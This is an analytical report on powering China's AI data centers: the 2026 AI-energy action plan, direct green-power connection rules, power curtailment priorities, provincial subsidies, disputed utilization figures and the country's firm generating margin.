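The government's main response to this mismatch is the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). The NDRC, the NEA, MIIT and the National Data Administration dated it April 8, 2026 and published it a month later. Half of the plan covers using AI in the energy industry, for example to forecast wind output, and the other half covers energy for AI.

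*人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”* (王林, 2026) reports that the plan sets 29 tasks in ten areas. Officials are to write power supply standards for computing facilities that account for each facility's size, voltage and type of computing, and for how much wind and solar power the local grid already carries. They are also to use a project's share of green power as a reference when deciding where to locate it. The plan encourages data centers to install grid-forming storage, meaning batteries whose electronics can hold voltage and frequency steady on their own. It also calls for exploring direct supply from nuclear plants and hydrogen, which, unlike solar panels, could provide power at night.

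The most ambitious item is a set of pilots that would pair AI computing facilities on the scale of 1 GW with their own energy systems. The wording, given in GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026), calls for officials to choose regions with suitable conditions, including enough water. A facility that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh, almost four times the planned demand of Zhongwei's data centers. If Beijing wanted to build a very large training site for a state AI project, these pilots would be an obvious way to do it. But the wording sets conditions only for regions and does not reserve the sites for state-owned operators.

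The plan's goals are too vague to measure progress against. It calls for China to have the beginnings of a safe, green and economical energy supply for AI by 2027, and a clean energy supply for computing that is among the best in the world by 2030. According to China Policy, the plan widens what companies can trade but leaves prices to a power market that is still unfinished. Liu Mingyang, deputy head of the NEA's electricity department, said coordination between computing and electricity is at an early stage.

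### Direct connections for one user and for several

The plan relies heavily on green power direct connections, which are dedicated lines from wind and solar plants to their users. In most projects, the plant and the user share one connection to the public grid, and the user can draw power through it when the wind drops. The plant has no grid connection of its own, and off-grid projects are not connected to the public grid at all.

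The May 2025 rules for single users require developers to size the wind and solar plant to fit the load, which prevents them from attaching a small data center to a huge solar farm and leaving the grid to deal with the surplus. Each year, the user must take at least 60% of the electricity the plant could produce, and this must cover at least 30% of the user's consumption, rising to 35% by 2030. Provinces generally may not let the project export more than 20% of its possible output to the grid, and where no spot market runs continuously, it may not export at all. The user, the generating company or a joint venture of the two can own the plant.

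The May 2026 rules extend the arrangement to groups of users. GMT8 Press' *Two departments* (2026) shows that the 60%, 30% and 35% thresholds stay the same and that households and farms cannot take part. Caixin's *China Expands Policy Allowing Renewables to Supply Multiple Users Directly* (2026) attributes the change to the growth of wind and solar, which strains the grid and leaves much western output unused. Several users can also support a larger plant than one could, and their demand may peak at different times. In June, the NDRC and the NEA again backed direct connections for data centers in the national energy plan, as Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters.

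Inner Mongolia's September 2026 rules show how much control remains with the authorities. They give priority to computing along with hydrogen and related fuels, and they let both existing and new centers in the Horinger cluster share a project with other users. A group led by a data center would go through roughly these steps:

1. The users and the generator set up a company to take responsibility for the project. Private firms can invest in it, but grid companies cannot.
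2. The project company obtains a letter of support from the provincial grid company. If it wants to connect at 220 or 330 kV, which is the upper limit, regional and national energy officials first organize a special safety assessment.
3. Outside experts assess the project, and the city-level energy authority approves it.
4. The users start building. Only then may the authority approve the matching amount of wind and solar.
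5. The project company signs supply agreements of at least ten years with its users and generators.

Except in hydrogen projects, the group may not export power to the public grid, which is stricter than the national rule. It pays its share of grid charges and other system costs, and dispatchers retain authority over it. If the data center fails to reach its planned load, the project company has to find new users or apply to close the project.

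A direct connection may therefore save a company from waiting for some public grid works, but the grid company still has to agree to it. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology told China Policy that electricity from direct connections still costs more per kilowatt-hour than subsidized grid power or an ordinary purchase contract. Developers seem willing to pay more. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) counts 99 approved projects nationwide by April 2026, serving all kinds of industry, with 34.05 GW of wind and solar, averaging about 344 MW each. An NEA official later put the number at 105, and Dialogue Earth reports that half came from private enterprises, so the state has not reserved this route for its own companies.

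### Zhongwei and Ulanqab

Two of the best-known sites have almost the same planned demand but very different amounts of dedicated generation. At Zhongwei in Ningxia, a 500 MW solar farm began supplying data centers directly in early May 2026. A 1.5 GW wind farm about 40 km to the south was due to follow in September. The state-owned generator Datang, which operates both, told Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) that they could together meet the cluster's yearly demand of about 2.29 TWh, including centers still to come. The average load is

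2.29 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 261 MW.

Datang is thus building 2,000 MW of nameplate capacity, nearly eight times the average load of 261 MW, and the plants will still fall short at some hours. On a calm night the solar farm produces nothing, and if the wind farm ran at 5% of its capacity, it would supply 75 MW, leaving the data centers 186 MW short. At noon on a sunny day, the solar farm alone might produce 400 MW, 139 MW more than the average load. Batteries that could carry the full load through ten hours without wind or sun would have to hold about 2.6 gigawatt-hours.

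The solar and wind farms should generate more than enough electricity over a whole year. If the solar farm ran for the equivalent of 1,500 hours at full output and the wind farm for 2,200, both typical for northern China, they would generate about 4 TWh, or 1.8 times what the data centers need. Datang will probably have to sell much of that to other customers or let it go to waste. Xinhua's description of green power "around the clock" is therefore true of the yearly total and of many nights, but the data centers will still need the grid.

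Zhongjin Data's base in Ulanqab has a smaller plant. China Policy reports that its 300 MW station, a combination of wind, solar and storage, covers about 40% of a planned 2.1 TWh a year. That demand is an average load of about 240 MW, of which the station supplies

0.40 × 240 MW = 96 MW.

The other 144 MW has to come from elsewhere. The operator buys green power on the market to fill part of the gap, and the public grid is the last of four layers of supply. On a still evening, once the batteries are empty, the grid may have to power the entire base.

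| | Zhongwei | Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated plant | 500 MW solar, 1.5 GW wind | 300 MW wind and solar, with storage |
| Planned yearly demand | 2.29 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Average load | 261 MW | 240 MW |
| Share of yearly demand covered | All, on paper | About 40% |
| Nameplate capacity per MW of average load | 7.7 MW | 1.25 MW |

Both show that dedicated wind and solar can replace much of the energy a data center would buy over a year, but very little of the grid capacity it needs on a night with little wind. State Grid or Inner Mongolia Power still has to build enough capacity for nearly the full load, unless the data center installs a lot of storage or can reduce its demand.

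### Can data centers reduce their load on request?

Grid companies tried this three times in the second half of 2026. In July, State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary got 16 operators, including Alibaba, China Telecom and GDS, to reduce their load by 97.8 MW within a two-hour window. *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) compares this to turning off almost 140,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In August, 11 computing centers in State Grid Jibei's area freed up more than 100 MW in about ten minutes during an evening peak. In September, two data centers in Wuhan connected 15 MW of adjustable demand to Hubei's virtual power plant, a platform that lets dispatchers use many small resources like one power station. The Wuhan trial involved a market transaction.

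The northern Hebei trial is the most impressive because ten minutes is fast enough to help when a power plant fails or demand jumps unexpectedly. The Shanghai result is harder to interpret because operators lowered the servers' power use but also switched to backup diesel generators and moved tasks to data centers in other regions. Running a diesel generator relieves the grid without making the computing more flexible, and a task that moves elsewhere still uses electricity there. Li's article does not break down the 97.8 MW by method.

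All three are small compared with planners' targets. Virtual power plants across China could adjust 16.85 GW in 2025, and the power system plan sets a target of more than 50 GW by 2030. Shanghai made data centers one of five main resources in its 2025-2027 virtual power plant plan, which has a target of 1.6 GW for 2026. The July trial amounted to about 6% of that 2026 target.

Most operators have little interest in going further. A person in the industry told 中国证券报 (2026) that most computing clusters still run as fixed loads, even though training jobs could in theory be adjusted to match wind and solar output. The newspaper found no standard way for computing investors, renewable generators and the grid to share the costs and gains. Yue Hao says that income from virtual power plants or savings from off-peak electricity rarely make up for the risk to computing work. A voltage dip of a few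 milliseconds can corrupt a training run, and Yue cites an Amazon estimate that a minute's interruption costs $5 million.

A rough sum shows the problem. Suppose a data center cuts 10 MW for two hours and receives 5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, many times the normal price of electricity. It earns

10,000 kW × 2 hours × 5 yuan = 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000.

At Amazon's rate of loss, an outage would cost more than this payment in less than a fifth of a second. A typical Chinese data center would lose far less than Amazon, but an operator losing 1% as much would still lose the full amount of the payment in 18 seconds.

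Electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, according to industry estimates that Xinhua reports, but those costs exclude the chips, and a company that has spent billions on chips loses money whenever they stand idle. Liu Zhi of Tsinghua University adds that energy teams inside the big internet companies have no authority to redirect computing, while the teams that do have it see no reason to take risks for savings that are tiny relative to revenue. An operator like Zhongjin Data is better placed to shift its computing because it has its own wind and solar station and customers whose work can wait. It can treat more than 30% of the Ulanqab base's capacity as flexible.

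Grid companies can read the meter at a data center's connection, but they cannot see which jobs are running inside, so they have to rely on the operator to tell them how much power it could cut. Wang Zesen says the grid companies, investors and regulators have not settled how to share this information.

### Who loses power first in a shortage

When voluntary cuts in power use are not enough, Chinese officials can order compulsory ones. The NDRC's national rules, *电力负荷管理办法（2023年版）*, distinguish between demand response, in which users adjust their consumption voluntarily and mostly for payment, and orderly power use (有序用电), which is compulsory. The NDRC is in charge nationally, local governments at county level and above organize the cuts in their own areas, and grid companies carry them out.

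Local plans determine whose power use is adjusted first. Shaanxi's draft rules start by shifting the operating hours of industries with high energy use and high emissions, a label that officials normally apply to sectors such as steel, cement and chemicals. Air conditioning comes next. Officials try voluntary demand response first, then cover any remaining shortfall with compulsory measures known as "orderly power use".

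Under Shenzhen's 2024 load management plan, *深圳市2024年电力负荷管理实施方案*, officials list users whose combined load equals 30% of the city's record peak and divide them into six levels of cuts, each equal to 5% of that peak. In a city with a record peak of 20 GW, each level would be 1 GW, and a shortage of 1.5 GW would reach the second level. The plan protects households, farms, and important public services. A commercial data center is not automatically protected, although one that runs hospital or government systems would have a good case for protection.

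Shanghai's winter plan, *2024年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2025), is more favorable to technology companies. Officials there are to call on virtual power plants first during brief shortages, and to protect important users, companies in strategic emerging industries and certain innovative small firms. An AI company would probably count as part of a strategic emerging industry, whether or not the state owned it. Beijing could ask local officials to put a state AI project on every protected list, but Shanghai's list might already include Alibaba's data centers.

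## Provincial land deals, subsidies and underused data centers

The local governments that draw up these protected lists also compete to attract data centers. They provide the land, grant most of the approvals and pay many of the subsidies, and some have built their own computing centers through state-owned investment companies. This competition helped China add capacity quickly after 2022 but left many centers with too few customers.

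### Why local officials compete

Provinces and cities set annual growth targets, and the Communist Party promotes officials partly on their economic record. A new data center improves that record quickly. In Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), the commentator Liu Xihe argues that Beijing asked for self-reliance in computing and local officials turned this into something they could build and report. Their superiors look at the money invested, the racks installed and the petaflops planned. A center can do well on these measures and still not suit an AI company, which cares more about whether a cluster runs reliably and what it costs to produce a million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

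Tax revenue gives local governments less reason to attract data centers than their share of it suggests. They keep half of the value-added tax (VAT) and 40% of most corporate income tax paid in their territory. But a data center that has just bought servers can deduct the VAT on that purchase from the VAT on its sales, so it may owe little for years, and a center that loses money owes no income tax. Officials also get credit for the investment at once, and because they change posts every few years, the losses may fall to a successor.

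Many local governments are therefore pursuing the same industry. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their plans for 2026-2030, according to a count by Yicai's research institute cited by Huxiu. In 2024 there were 458 tenders related to AI computing centers, and even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. Shaanxi was not on the hub list but built 22 large data centers in the hope of joining it, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

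### Land, tax relief and vouchers

Beijing limits how much farmland each province may turn into building land in a year, and provinces divide their allowance among cities and counties. A city that wants a data center has to use part of its allowance or find land that is already developed. It then sells the developer the right to use the site, for up to 50 years in the case of industrial land. The land ministry's 2006 price schedule set minimums from 60 yuan per square meter in the cheapest areas to 840 yuan in the most expensive. At those minimums, a 20-hectare campus would cost

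200,000 m² × 60 yuan = 12 million yuan, or 200,000 m² × 840 yuan = 168 million yuan.

The difference of 156 million yuan, about $23 million, matters to a landlord who supplies only the building, but it is tiny compared with the cost of the chips in a large AI center, which runs to billions of dollars. For an AI company, a local government's most useful contribution is probably a cleared site with permits, roads and a power connection.

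Under a national rule that runs to 2030, companies in encouraged industries in the west pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%, so only profitable companies benefit. Local governments add rent reductions, further tax benefits and housing support. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi that is a provincial hub but not a national one, subsidizes computing and electricity. Zhang and Xu report that it also set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund, with power and computing infrastructure as priorities, and has paid out 1.085 billion yuan.

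Computing vouchers go to customers, with the city paying part of a company's bill for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for training AI models, normally covering at most half of a contract. The Strategist notes that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer places can. Vouchers can therefore work against the national program by making it cheaper for AI companies to stay in rich cities.

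Construction grants and vouchers also attracted investors who knew little about computing and started projects without customers, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another article on Huxiu's site. In Zhengzhou, operators reportedly gave vouchers away to find users, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

### Half-price electricity for Chinese chips

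In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers if they used Chinese chips, according to a summary in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Centers that used Nvidia or AMD chips did not qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. The provinces were Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and the beneficiaries included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*.

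Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September, and companies complained to regulators that the Chinese replacements used more electricity. If a chip needs twice as much electricity for the same work, halving the price of power keeps the electricity bill the same.

A campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, gives a sense of the amounts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment draws 221 MW and that the whole campus cost $8.4 billion. With a PUE of 1.2 and full use all year, it would consume

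221 MW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.3 TWh.

At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, slightly above the price in Qingyang's computing park, the campus's yearly power bill would be about 930 million yuan. A 50% discount would save 465 million yuan ($69 million) a year, which is a large sum for a provincial budget but only 0.8% of what the campus cost.

Over three years, the full electricity bill would equal about 5% of the campus's capital cost. In their ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick quote a separate estimate that electricity makes up about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400 MW center. Cheap power can decide the choice between two western sites, but it can't do much to make an AI company that lacks chips competitive.

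The discounts seem to be compensation for a cost that Beijing had imposed, though The Strategist treats them as further evidence of weak demand for western data centers. The companies were complaining about the cost of running Chinese chips, which suggests that they were using them. Private companies also received the discounts, because provinces based eligibility on the chips used rather than on ownership.

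### Guizhou and Inner Mongolia

Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with few technology companies of its own, has gained from its early start in data centers, which began with China Telecom's campus. Apple has stored its Chinese customers' iCloud data there since 2018, with a state-owned partner. Irene and Nick, using 2025 data from the industry ministry's research academy, rank Guizhou fourth among provinces for computing, behind Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu.

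The financial return has been poor. The Strategist reports that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data center expansion and that its big data industry has had corruption problems. It also links the province's rank of 22nd by economic output to high debts. This is weak evidence about the data centers, because Guizhou was poor long before it had them and much of its borrowing paid for roads and bridges. In 2022, a state-owned company in Zunyi, Guizhou's second city, had to spread repayment of 15.6 billion yuan in bank loans over 20 years. It is unclear how much of the province's debt comes from computing.

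Debt limits what Guizhou can offer next. In late 2023 Beijing restricted state-funded projects in 12 heavily indebted regions, including all four western hubs. The central government was steering data centers toward provinces it was also telling to spend less. Inner Mongolia has since come off the list.

Inner Mongolia has benefited more from the AI boom. Huxiu attributes the rise of Ulanqab, a city in the region, to cheap electricity, strong official support and its closeness to Beijing. Ulanqab had about 1.2 GW of data centers online in 2025, and by June 2026 its operating and planned capacity was about 12.5 GW. Huxiu calls this a more than tenfold expansion, but the 2026 figure includes centers not yet built.

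Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET campus is a better guide to what is running. Epoch AI estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 123,000 Nvidia H100s, probably from Huawei chips, and expects its power to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. VNET is a data center landlord listed in the United States, and the chips may belong to ByteDance. If demand for the campus falls short, private investors will bear much of the loss.

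Hohhot, the provincial capital and home to the Horinger cluster, has some of the country's cheapest power for data centers. But even 郑行昱 and 牟雯波 (2026), in a favorable article in a newspaper published by the statistics bureau, say it needs to improve its utilization. In May 2026 the city opened a platform that sells computing and AI model services by the token. The Beijing News (2026), in *卖算力，西部城市“发家致富”新路子？*, asks whether selling computing could be a new way for western cities to get rich. Trading is still at an early stage, and officials have not yet shown that it will be large.

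Inner Mongolia's costs also differ in form from Guizhou's loans. If the province gave the VNET campus the full discount, someone would have to cover about 465 million yuan every year, and that amount would rise as the campus grew.

### What the utilization figures measure

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, wants the industry to report whether a chip is installed, whether a customer has rented it, and whether it is doing useful work. Zheng pointed out in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that a chip can be installed and rented but still do nothing. Most well-known figures for idle capacity in China mix these measures or leave them undefined.

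The most alarming estimate, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused, is also among the oldest. MIT Technology Review took it from Chinese news outlets, and AIwire (2025) repeated it in March 2025. It covers centers that opened around the end of 2024, just before models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek led many investors to expect that AI would need less computing.

In July 2025 four people told Reuters that utilization was around 20% to 30%, in a story carried by Malay Mail. The story did not define the term. One western center, which Irene and Nick describe from a state newspaper's account, had rack occupancy below 50%, and the servers in those racks were less than 30% used. Multiplying the two gives

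0.50 × 0.30 = 15%,

so the center was delivering less than 15% of the computing its racks could have held. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

The best-defined national figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. *警惕算力泡沫* reports that AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026) repeated the percentage in October 2026 alongside data for June 2026, so the 2025 figure is easy to mistake for a newer one.

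The academy's count also seems to leave out much of the country's computing:

3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 434,000 cards.

China had about 1.9 million petaflops of AI capacity in March 2026. Supplying that would take nearly 2 million H100s at 16-bit precision, or a larger number of weaker cards. Growth since 2025 explains only part of the gap between this figure and the chip count. The count probably also omits many of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves, which are likely to be used more heavily.

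Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gave a similar number in mid-2026, saying that AI chips in Chinese computing centers average less than 30% utilization. Zhang's calculation multiplies how fast the chips run, compared with their specifications, by how fully they are loaded:

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

*警惕算力泡沫* concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing sits idle. It gets this figure by multiplying 0.5, for capacity that lacks work, by 0.6, for software and hardware that fall short of their rated speed. This overstates the problem, because the second shortfall occurs everywhere, even when there is enough work. Meta reported getting 38% to 43% of its chips' theoretical peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on a fully occupied cluster.

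According to the grid engineer Yue Hao, northwestern data centers reach 30% of their planned electricity load by their fifth year. This figure doesn't show how busy the newer AI centers are, because it measures electricity rather than computing and describes older centers. Those in their fifth year in 2026 opened around 2021, before the national program began and before ChatGPT was released. Their developers may also have requested far more power than they expected to need.

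| Figure | What it measures | Period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | New computing capacity, method unclear | Around the end of 2024 | Chinese outlets, through AIwire |
| 20-30% | "Utilization," undefined | Mid-2025 | Four Reuters sources, in Malay Mail |
| 36.8% | Card-hours used as a share of card-hours supplied | 2025 | Research academy data, in *警惕算力泡沫* |
| Under 30% | Actual output as a share of the chips' rated output | Mid-2026 | Zhang Jin, in *警惕算力泡沫* |
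| 30% by the fifth year | Electrical load as a share of plan | Centers opened around 2021 or earlier | Yue Hao, in China Policy |

### Whether AI demand has filled the gap

Demand has grown enormously since most of these reports. Chinese users and companies went from about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. The research academy put growth in demand for AI computing at 417% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier, and growth in supply at 128%. If customers had been using 25% of capacity in early 2025 and their use had grown at the same rate as demand, the share a year later would have been

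25% × 5.17 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 57%.

The true figure may well be lower, because some of the demand was for chips that Chinese data centers did not have.

*算力机柜“一柜难求”背后* (2026), a September report from Xinhua's financial service based on visits to Qingyang and Zhongwei, found racks in short supply. China Telecom had leased its entire operating building in Qingyang to one large customer. An official in Zhongwei said that companies were arriving with orders and waiting for buildings to be finished.

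The two sides sometimes cite the same project. Huxiu lists a 5.1-billion-yuan computing center in Qingyang, with 8,860 racks in its first phase, as an example of officials building more centers while others stand empty. The Xinhua report describes the same first phase as a rush job for a customer who needs the racks by the end of October. A customer's order is better evidence of demand than a national average, so the project was probably justified.

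Utilization varies by type of center. Guo, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, found that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips were running close to full, while most with lesser-known brands were idle. Among medium-sized centers, which have around a thousand chips, the best reached 60% to 85% utilization, but most state-owned and western ones reached only 25% to 45%. Clusters of 10,000 chips had generally filled more than 70% of their racks, but their server utilization was only 25% to 40%.

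Guo and the research academy both identify local state-owned platforms as a weak spot. The academy's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) singles out centers led by local governments or state platforms as needing to become more useful. Guo describes the big telecom carriers, which are also state-owned, as profitable overall, so state ownership alone is a poor explanation for idle computing. The carriers have customers across the country and engineers to serve them, while many local platforms built data halls and waited for tenants, as they might have with an industrial park.

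Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) explain in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* how data centers can have high vacancy during a shortage of AI capacity. Operators built much of the older stock to rent out in small pieces, while the large AI companies want whole buildings. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 facilities totaling over 24 GW. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it.

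Guo contrasts China's 36.8% with a 1% vacancy rate in North America. The comparison is unfair to China because the Chinese figure measures the use of chips, while vacancy measures unrented space. An American company can rent an entire building and leave many of its chips idle. The gap in rented space is still probably large. Sinnet, a Chinese data center company, had only about 60% of its racks occupied in 2025 and lost 759 million yuan that year.

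Full buildings do not guarantee good profits either. China Telecom's deputy operations manager in Qingyang expects a building to take eight to ten years to pay for itself. Large AI companies have enough bargaining power to push rents down, so they may end up with much of the benefit of local subsidies.

### Beijing's response

The central government had begun to worry before the 2026 surge. Spending on state computing projects rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents that Reuters reviewed. In early 2025 the NDRC began a national assessment and tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20. A person familiar with the matter said the NDRC wanted developers to show a contract with a computing customer and meet a minimum utilization rate. The rule against new large centers in cities with occupancy below 50% was already in place.

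Reuters counted 11 canceled data center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. The annual rate rose about sixfold, but state spending had grown tenfold, so cancellations may not have become more common relative to construction. Some local governments probably withdrew because they doubted the returns, without any order from Beijing.

Xi Jinping criticized the provinces at a high-level party meeting in July 2025. He named AI, computing power and new energy vehicles and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" According to The Strategist, he also warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave their posts before the debts come due.

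The rebuke does not seem to have reduced the number of projects for long. Irene and Nick cite nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation in late 2024, with almost 400 more under construction or planned. By June 2026, according to Huxiu, more than 500 were operating and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned, as local governments and companies had replaced the finished projects with new ones. Stronger demand explains some of this, but not why more than a third of China's cities still name AI as an industry to develop.

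### Connecting the idle computers

Beijing's other response is to sell the spare capacity. MIIT's 2025 plan for connecting computing centers, *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for common standards and a national platform by 2026, and for connecting most of the country's public computing by 2028. An operator would register its machines and receive a code showing who owns them, where they are and what they can do. A customer would state what it needed, and a regional or industry platform would find suitable machines and a network route to them. The job would then run through a standard interface, regardless of which company owned the center.

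Guo reports that by October 2026 the network had connected 578 computing pools in all 31 mainland provinces. Customers can find a connected pool, but it may not suit their work.

Distance is one obstacle. The program's backbone links can be fast, but Guo cites places with a delay of 100 milliseconds to Shanghai, far too long for some factory and driving systems. Data-heavy jobs also take time to move. Sending a petabyte of training data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes

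8,000,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Customers may find it cheaper to wait for a machine nearby than to move the data twice.

Combining different kinds of chips is a harder problem. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it runs well on Huawei's, and engineers may have to repeat the work for each smaller brand. In most large training runs, the chips exchange results after every step. If most of them take one second per step and a slower brand takes two, the fast chips spend half their time waiting. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they then have to balance differences in memory and networking as well. Guo says efficiency still falls sharply when operators mix chips.

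Chen Yili, an engineer at the research academy, is more optimistic and told a conference in 2025 that customers would not need to know which chips they were using. That is realistic for small inference jobs, where a single server can answer a request. MIIT's plan is much more ambitious and calls for mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips that could train the largest models. If engineers achieved that, a state AI project could use hardware that is now idle. For now, such a project would do far better with one large cluster of identical chips.

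### Waste or early building

The Strategist attributes the empty centers to a program that Beijing failed to control. Provinces copied one another, put centers in places with too few customers and engineers, and kept adding capacity after warnings from top officials. Irene and Nick agree that poorer provinces may lose the most. They also argue that most new computing is still going to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, which would make the western program less important than its name suggests.

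A more favorable interpretation is that China built early and demand is now catching up. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that China Telecom's research institute expects the country to use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030, an increase of more than 350-fold in four years. China Telecom sells computing and has an interest in a high forecast, but even a tenth of that growth would fill many server racks.

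The return on building early depends on what a province built. *警惕算力泡沫* warns that AI equipment may lose its value within two years, while Guo reports that some high-end chips were worth 70% of their original price after five years. Both can be right, because export controls have made the best chips scarce and few customers want an old chip from a minor brand. Buildings can also become outdated. The head of the investment company behind the Qingyang project says some early data centers may stand empty because their ceilings are too low for the liquid cooling that dense AI racks need.

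China also has little reason to build data halls years in advance. Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW center in less than 12 months, so a province could wait for a customer before starting. A large substation can take three to five years, so the power connection is the most useful thing to build early. In a half-empty park, a working substation may be worth more to an AI company than the unused servers.

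Such parks would give a state AI project more places to start quickly, if it had the chips. The sites that combine large clusters, cheap power and chips that customers want are mostly busy. To use one, Beijing would have to displace tenants such as ByteDance or persuade them to share.

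## How large China's electricity surplus is and how much of it can be used

A substation in a half-empty park is useful to an AI company only if the grid behind it has power to spare. The national totals suggest that it does. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of world output and 2.4 times the American total, according to Yew and Wen. The current Five-Year Plan calls for another 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable, which would bring the total to about 5,400 GW.

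The target works out to 300 GW a year, and builders are keeping up with it. They added 543 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects, about ten times what American companies added. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reported that China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity by the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind. The total was 270 GW higher than at the start of the year.

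Output has grown more slowly than capacity. The average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power in those ten months, 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. Ten months contain about 7,300 hours, so the fleet produced about a third of what it would have produced running constantly at full power.

### What the spare-capacity estimates measure

Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. The bank's analysts said in November 2025 that this would be more than three times what all the world's data centers will need by 2030, Energy Connects reports. If China has 5,400 GW of nameplate capacity in 2030 and a peak load of perhaps 1,900 GW, the difference is 3,500 GW, almost nine times the bank's figure. The analysts must have discounted wind and solar heavily.

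The reserve margin of at least 80% to 100% that David Fishman described to Roytburg fits a different calculation, nameplate capacity set against peak load. At the end of 2021, for example, China had about 2,380 GW, and its peak that year was about 1,190 GW:

(2,380 − 1,190) ÷ 1,190 = 100%.

Yet a nameplate margin of 100% did not prevent blackouts and factory shutdowns in 2021. They hit roughly 20 provinces, mainly because of high coal prices, according to Changemakr's *China's coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste*.

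Fishman's comparison with the United States has a similar problem. American grid planners count only the output they expect from a wind or solar farm at peak demand, so their 15% is close to a firm margin. Comparing it with a Chinese nameplate margin makes the gap look much wider than it is.

### From nameplate to firm capacity

China's highest load so far is 1,557 GW, which Xinhua reported for August 7, 2026. Against October's capacity, the nameplate margin is

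4,160 − 1,557 = 2,603 GW, or 167% of the peak.

The firm margin depends on how much each kind of plant can deliver at the worst moment. The NDRC has provided something close to an official reliability factor for wind and solar. *全国用电负荷创15.18亿千瓦历史新高* (魏, 2026) reported that a wind and solar fleet of more than 1,900 GW delivered just over 600 GW, or about 32%, when load reached a record on July 10. But that record came at midday, and Liu Mingyang of the NEA warned later that month about extreme heat without wind and evening peaks without sun, according to Science and Technology Daily.

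The table below estimates how much generating capacity China could rely on during a hot, still evening. The nameplate figures are official or calculated from official totals, but the reliability factors are assumptions. The 85% for coal and gas allows for breakdowns, maintenance and output lost to hot weather. The 70% for the next group reflects a mix of hydropower plants, which rarely have enough water to run at full capacity, and nuclear plants, which nearly always run at full capacity.

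| Source | Nameplate capacity | Reliability factor | Firm capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and gas | 1,540 GW | 85% | 1,309 GW |
| Hydro, nuclear and biomass | 580 GW | 70% | 406 GW |
| Wind | 710 GW | 5% | 36 GW |
| Solar | 1,330 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Batteries and other new storage | 167 GW | Full charge spread over four hours | 109 GW |
| Total | 4,160 GW, excluding storage | | 1,860 GW |

The coal and gas figure comes from the end-of-September totals of the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association. The storage figure needs a separate calculation because batteries run out. The NEA puts China's new storage at 167 GW and 435 gigawatt-hours, enough for 2.6 hours at full power. If the evening peak lasts four hours, the batteries can supply

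435 GWh ÷ 4 hours ≈ 109 GW.

The firm margin is therefore

1,860 − 1,557 = 303 GW, or 19% of the peak.

That is less than an eighth of the nameplate margin. Grid operators also have to keep capacity in reserve for sudden failures. A reserve of 5% of load would take another 78 GW, leaving about 225 GW for new customers.

The result depends mostly on coal. Each five-percentage-point change in coal and gas availability changes the margin by 77 GW, so the margin would be about 150 GW at 75% availability and 380 GW at 90%. The result also depends on the assumption of evening conditions. At midday, with wind and solar at the NDRC's 32%, the same method gives a margin of about 800 GW without batteries.

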